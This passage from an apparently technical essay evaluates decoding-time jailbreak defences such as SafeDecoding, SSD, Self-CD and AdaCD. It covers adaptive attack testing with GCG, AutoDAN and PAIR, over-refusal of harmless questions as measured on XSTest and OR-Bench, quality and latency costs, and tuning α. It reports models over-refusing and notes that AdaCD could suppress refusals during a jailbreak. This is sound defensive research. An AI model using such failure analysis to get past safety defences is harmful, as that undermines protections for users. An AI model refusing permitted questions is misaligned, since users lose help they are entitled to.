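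A fair experiment would compare random settings with a fixed setting that refuses the same share of harmless requests. The attacker would get the same number of attempts against each, and a request would count as broken if any attempt succeeded. Averaging the success rate over single attempts would make the random settings look safer than they are.

### What a credible report states

A reader needs four pieces of information to judge an adaptive test. The first is what the attacker could access. For a contrastive defence, a report of the test should state this separately for each of the two models, since an attacker may have the weights of one and only text from the other. It should also say whether the attacker knew α, m and the size of the sample space.

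The attacker's budget matters as much. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short piece of text. The report should give the number of queries or the computing time per request, and the number of attempts allowed against the final system. It should also show that the same search with the same budget breaks the undefended model.

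The judge's errors matter more in adaptive attacks than in static ones. If a search uses an automatic judge to score its attempts, it may find harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues found such judges unreliable and checked all their successful attacks by hand. A tester should use one judge to guide the search and a different one to count successes, with the same checks by human readers as in a static test.

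Finally, the report should give the worst case for each request. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and keeping the best one for each input. Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests, the worst-case success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a s_{a,i}$$

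The worst-case rate, meaning the share of requests broken by at least one attack, can be much higher than the success rate of the best single attack, because different attacks may work on different requests. Xu and colleagues tested GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on the same 50 requests. On Guanaco with SafeDecoding, these attacks succeeded on nine, five and three requests respectively, so the best single attack had a success rate of 18%. The worst-case rate was also 18% if GCG broke every request that the other two did, and 34% if no request was broken by more than one attack. The published averages do not show where in this range the rate fell, but a table with one row per request would.

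## Measuring refusals, answer quality and speed for ordinary users

Most people who use a chat service never attempt a jailbreak, but a decoding-time defence can still affect them. It may make the model refuse harmless requests, give worse answers or respond more slowly. Testers have a standard measure for each of these effects, but each measure can be misleading.

### A refusal that neither model preferred

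Suppose someone asks how to shoot a portrait in low light. The word "shoot" makes the expert model slightly wary, but both models would rather help. With invented probabilities, SafeDecoding's formula gives these values:

| Token | Original | Expert | Value at α = 2 | Value at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

At the default α of 3, the answer opens with "Sorry", even though the expert running alone would have opened with "Sure".

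The α at which this happens follows from the condition for a refusal to win. Let $D$ be the original model's lead for the helpful opening over the refusal, and $E$ the expert's lead. If $D$ is positive and larger than $E$, refusal wins when

$$\alpha > \frac{D}{D - E}$$

Here the threshold is 0.88 / (0.88 − 0.50), or about 2.3. If the expert favours the helpful opening at least as strongly as the original model does, no α produces a refusal.

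The example assumes that "Sorry" is in the sample space. On borderline questions, refusals and helpful openings do both seem to be among the most likely first tokens. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and the undefended model refused. Its most likely first tokens were "I" (60.8%), "As" (20.7%), "It" (16.1%), "Kill" (0.87%) and "Sure" (0.41%). This is the reverse of the GCG example on Vicuna, because the helpful openings are still on the list but much less likely. For questions like this one, the sample space would probably include refusals.

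### Counting refusals of harmless questions

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues put them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted refusals in two ways.

| Defence | Judging model | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Recovery training | 29.6% | 49.2% |

According to the judging model, SafeDecoding raised the number of refused questions from 50 to 71, and SSD raised it to 52. Two extra refusals are too few to distinguish SSD from no defence. Phrase matching counted 97 extra refusals with SafeDecoding, nearly five times the judging model's 21.

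At least 93 SafeDecoding answers must have contained a listed phrase even though the judge did not count them as refusals. SafeDecoding probably produces many of these answers itself, because it favours cautious wording for the first two tokens, after which the original model may answer the question anyway. Counting such answers as refusals makes SafeDecoding look safer against attacks, but also more restrictive on ordinary questions.

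The measured refusal rate can also be too low, depending on how the judge classifies an answer that refuses and then helps. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 to count such answers as refusals, along with answers that only suggest an alternative. Under that rule, undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 54.4% of XSTest's harmless questions with a safety system prompt and 38.0% without one. Wang and colleagues' figure for the same undefended model was 20.0%. The judge and the system prompt can therefore affect the measured refusal rate more than the defence does.

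A more useful test counts full refusals, partial refusals and full answers separately, using the same judge and system prompt with and without the defence. Separate counts matter because a full refusal is worse for the user than a good answer that starts with an unnecessary apology.

SSD's good result did not carry over to Llama 3. Qi, Lyu and colleagues reran SSD on three newer models and used WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, to classify the responses. OR-Bench and OKTest are two other sets of harmless questions that look harmful.

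| Original model | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.2% → 49.6% | 67.2% → 99.3% | 25.3% → 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.6% → 16.4% | 78.7% → 76.0% | 27.3% → 30.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 4.8% | 30.6% → 35.0% | 9.7% → 8.7% |

With SSD, Llama 3 also refused 99.9% of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence in SSD's favor because the model refused nearly every question in OR-Bench.

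The expert may explain the difference. Qi, Lyu and colleagues trained their own experts for Gemma and Qwen, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. For Llama 3 they probably used Wang and colleagues' expert, which would have only 1 billion. If that expert refuses borderline questions far more often than the original model does, the two will disagree and SSD will switch to its safer scheme. Logging the match ratio on XSTest would test this. The rerun comes from a study presenting a rival method, but a general bias against SSD is an unlikely cause because the increase was large on one model and the changes on the others were small.

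### What quality scores miss

Xu and colleagues measured answer quality with MT-Bench and 800 instructions from Just-Eval. Each cell gives the score before and after SafeDecoding.

| Score | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.70 → 6.63 | 6.38 → 6.07 |
| Just-Eval, helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.25 → 4.07 | 4.15 → 3.93 |
| Just-Eval, depth | 3.92 → 3.71 | 3.97 → 3.83 |
| Just-Eval, clarity | 4.78 → 4.84 | 4.89 → 4.82 |
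| Just-Eval, factual accuracy | 4.34 → 4.40 | 4.42 → 4.34 |

Contrasting token probabilities during decoding lowered MT-Bench scores only slightly, by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2. Self-Examination, which filters finished answers, cut Llama 2's score to 1.31, apparently because it flagged many harmless answers.

Vicuna's average helpfulness score fell by 0.175, but the average does not show how the loss was spread across answers. Every answer may have become slightly worse, or about 5% of answers may have turned into refusals that scored 1 while the rest stayed the same. A tester can distinguish these cases by counting refusals to ordinary questions and averaging the scores of the remaining answers.

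Tone also affects the scores that judging models give. In Wang and colleagues' tests, recovery training raised Vicuna's Just-Eval score for engagement from 3.93 to 4.36. Vicuna had learned to use openings such as "Of course! I'm happy to help" from ordinary answers in the training data. Fine-tuning on those ordinary answers alone raised the score to 4.46. The retrained model's answers were also longer, but when Wang and colleagues held them to about the original length, the score was still 4.31. A defence that changes the first words of an answer can therefore raise or lower such scores without changing the content.

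Problems with one correct answer are less open to this effect. Wang and colleagues also ran GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Original model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% | 15.5% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.9% | 14.6% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.3% | 31.5% | 26.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.8% | not tested | 75.2% | 10.3% |

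SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score by more than a third. In the same study, its helpfulness on Just-Eval fell only from 4.12 to 3.95, so a builder who used only Just-Eval would have missed most of the damage. Changing the opening of a response might lead the model to state an answer immediately instead of working through the steps, but nobody seems to have checked this. Comparing the first sentences of a few dozen solutions with and without the defence would be a first test.

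SSD did better than SafeDecoding on Vicuna and worse on both Llama 2 models. On the 13-billion-parameter model, SSD lost 5.8 points and SafeDecoding lost 0.8, probably because SSD's small expert influences the whole answer.

It is unclear what the GSM8K figures measure. Wang and colleagues describe them as accuracy but say they used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. If they applied it to whole solutions, a solution with a wrong result would still get credit for wording that matches the reference. The scores of 15.9% for Llama 2 and 81.8% for Llama 3.1 are so far apart that they look more like shares of correct results, so Wang and colleagues may have applied ROUGE-1 only to the final number. A new test should compare only final numbers.

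### Time per token and what it leaves out

Both studies measure speed by dividing the average time per token with the defence by the time without it. A value below 1 means the defended system is faster.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| SSD | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

SSD's drafting cuts the time per token to 0.71 times that of the undefended model, which yields about 40% more tokens per second. Qi, Lyu and colleagues measured ratios from 0.87 to 0.95 on their three newer models. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, whose 4-billion-parameter draft model is half its size.

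The mix of prompts affects the ratio. Xu and colleagues sampled ten prompts from each of six attacks and 20 ordinary ones from Just-Eval, so three quarters of the sample were attacks. Refusals tend to be short, so two extra expert steps add proportionally more time to them. If each step takes as long as one of the original model's, the two add 10% to a 20-token refusal but only 1% to a 200-token answer. Ordinary users may therefore see a smaller slowdown than the published ratio suggests. The same table in the SafeDecoding paper lists a ratio of 0.88 for the perplexity filter, although checking a prompt cannot make a model write faster. The ratio is probably below 1 because the prompts the filter rejected got ready-made refusals.

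The average time per token also doesn't show how long the user waits for the answer to start. Under SafeDecoding, both models must process the whole prompt before the first token can be chosen. If the server runs them one after the other, that wait roughly doubles, and the user will notice when the prompt contains a long document. The delay may barely change the average when it is spread over an answer of several hundred tokens.

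The ratio also leaves out memory use. SafeDecoding's expert can share the original model's weights, but it needs its own cache of intermediate results for the prompt. The server can delete this cache after the second token. SSD keeps its expert, TinyLlama, running for the whole answer. TinyLlama adds about 16% to the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% to that of a 13-billion-parameter one.

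Batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together, also affects speed. Checking several drafted tokens at once adds almost no time when the processor has spare capacity, as it usually does with a single request. On a busy server, every rejected draft token uses capacity that another request could have used, so SSD's advantage may shrink or disappear. SafeDecoding complicates batching because new requests need two models while those past the second token need one. A builder choosing between the two methods should measure the time to the first token, total time per answer, peak memory and requests served per second, using ordinary prompts at the expected load.

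### Using a contrast to reduce refusals

The same arithmetic can also make a model refuse less. Self-CD, the method of Shi, Wang and colleagues, runs one model with and without a system prompt that emphasises safety. It treats the difference as a measure of excessive caution and subtracts it:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,(y_{\text{safe}} - y_{\text{plain}})$$

Here $y_{\text{safe}}$ and $y_{\text{plain}}$ are the model's scores for the next token with and without the safety prompt. A larger α means less caution, the opposite of its effect in SafeDecoding. At α = 1, the safety-prompt scores cancel out, leaving the plain model's scores. At the recommended 2.5, the method moves the scores beyond the plain model's, even further from those with the safety prompt.

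The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that two models refused.

| α | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.8 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

Across eight models, Self-CD cut the average refusal rate on these questions from 37% with the safety prompt to 5%. Shi, Wang and colleagues chose α on the same questions, which makes the result look better than it should. OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions containing alarming words, is a fairer check, and the average there fell from 28% to 7%. Removing the safety prompt lowered the averages to 21% and 14%, which is at least half of Self-CD's improvement on each set, and it takes no extra computation.

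They found the defended answers to harmful requests nearly as harmless as the originals, but they used pairwise comparisons, which do not show how many requests the model stopped refusing. Qi, Lyu and colleagues counted refusals, and the table gives the average refusal rates over three sets of harmless questions and three sets of plain harmful requests, before and after Self-CD.

| Original model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
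|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% → 19.9% | 99.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.2% → 36.5% | 99.7% → 94.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% → 8.7% | 99.4% → 93.4% |

The time per token doubled, and the average helpfulness score fell from 4.75 to 3.63. Dang and colleagues found little benefit even on harmless questions, where the refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 6.3% on Llama 3.1 and from 13.7% to 14.8% on Gemma 2, but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5.

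Part of the quality loss may come from implausible tokens. Qi, Lyu and colleagues' method, AdaCD, considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. When they removed this limit, Llama 3 often wrote garbled text, and its measured refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 56.8%. They point out that Self-CD has no such limit. The judge evidently labelled much of the garbled text as refusals, so automatic refusal counts can be misleading.

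AdaCD either promotes or suppresses refusals at each of the first ten tokens. To choose, it compares the model's predictions with and without a system prompt that tells the model to refuse. It promotes refusals if the most likely token is the same in both cases and the model is confident enough without the prompt. Otherwise it suppresses them. On average, refusals of harmless questions fell by 10.35 percentage points, refusals of plain harmful requests rose by 0.13 points, and time per token increased by 2% to 5%.

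AdaCD's rule is almost the reverse of SSD's. Both compare a cautious distribution with an ordinary one, but SSD treats disagreement as a sign of an attack, while AdaCD treats it as a sign of over-refusal. During a successful jailbreak, "Sure" is more likely than "Sorry" under the plain model, but "Sorry" is still more likely with the refusal prompt, so AdaCD would suppress the refusal. Its tests on harmful requests would not reveal this because they used no jailbreak text. AdaCD therefore cannot be relied on to stop jailbreaks, and disagreement alone cannot be relied on to distinguish an attack from an innocent question that contains an alarming word.

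### Choosing α from a safety and over-refusal curve

To choose α with users in mind, a builder needs to know how each value affects both attacks and harmless questions, and can get a first estimate without rerunning the system at every setting:

1. Log both models' first-token probabilities for a set of attack prompts and a set of harmless borderline questions.
2. For each prompt that the original model would answer, compute D / (D − E) from the leading helpful and refusing tokens in the sample space.
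3. For each α under consideration, count the prompts in each set whose threshold lies below it. These are the ones that would open with a refusal.
4. Generate full answers at the two or three most promising values and have a judge read them.

The last step is necessary because the first token does not settle the rest of the answer.

The first two columns below show invented results for the full answers. The mix of requests is also invented, with 100 attacks and 2,000 borderline questions among 100,000 requests.

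| α | Attacks that succeed | Borderline questions refused | Extra refusals per extra attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% | |
| 2 | 6% | 23% | 5 |
| 3 | 4% | 28% | 50 |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 100 |

Raising α from 2 to 3 stops two more attacks and refuses 100 more harmless questions. A company whose model could give dangerous technical help might accept that tradeoff, while a recipe site would probably stay at 2. Comparing only percentages would make the choice look closer than it is, because borderline questions are far more common than attacks in this example.

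A single score that combines safety and over-refusal is a poor guide to how a defence affects ordinary users. Dang and colleagues subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks stopped, so a one-point change in either counts equally. When they applied their activation-based defence to Qwen3-14B, attacks stopped rose from 72.7% to 79.1% and over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The combined score improved, although the model refused more than twice as many harmless questions.

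Small differences on the curve may also be noise. With 250 questions and a refusal rate of 28%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points either way, so the builder should test every setting on the same questions, as in the attack tests. The builder should then confirm the chosen α on questions that weren't used to choose it, preferably including some from the service's own traffic.

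If no value of α is acceptable, the expert needs retraining, since α only selects a point on the curve that the two models produce. Adding borderline questions with the original model's good answers to the 72 training refusals should make the expert more likely to answer such questions, and so raise the α at which the system starts refusing them. Nobody appears to have tested this for SafeDecoding, but it requires little more than another short training run.
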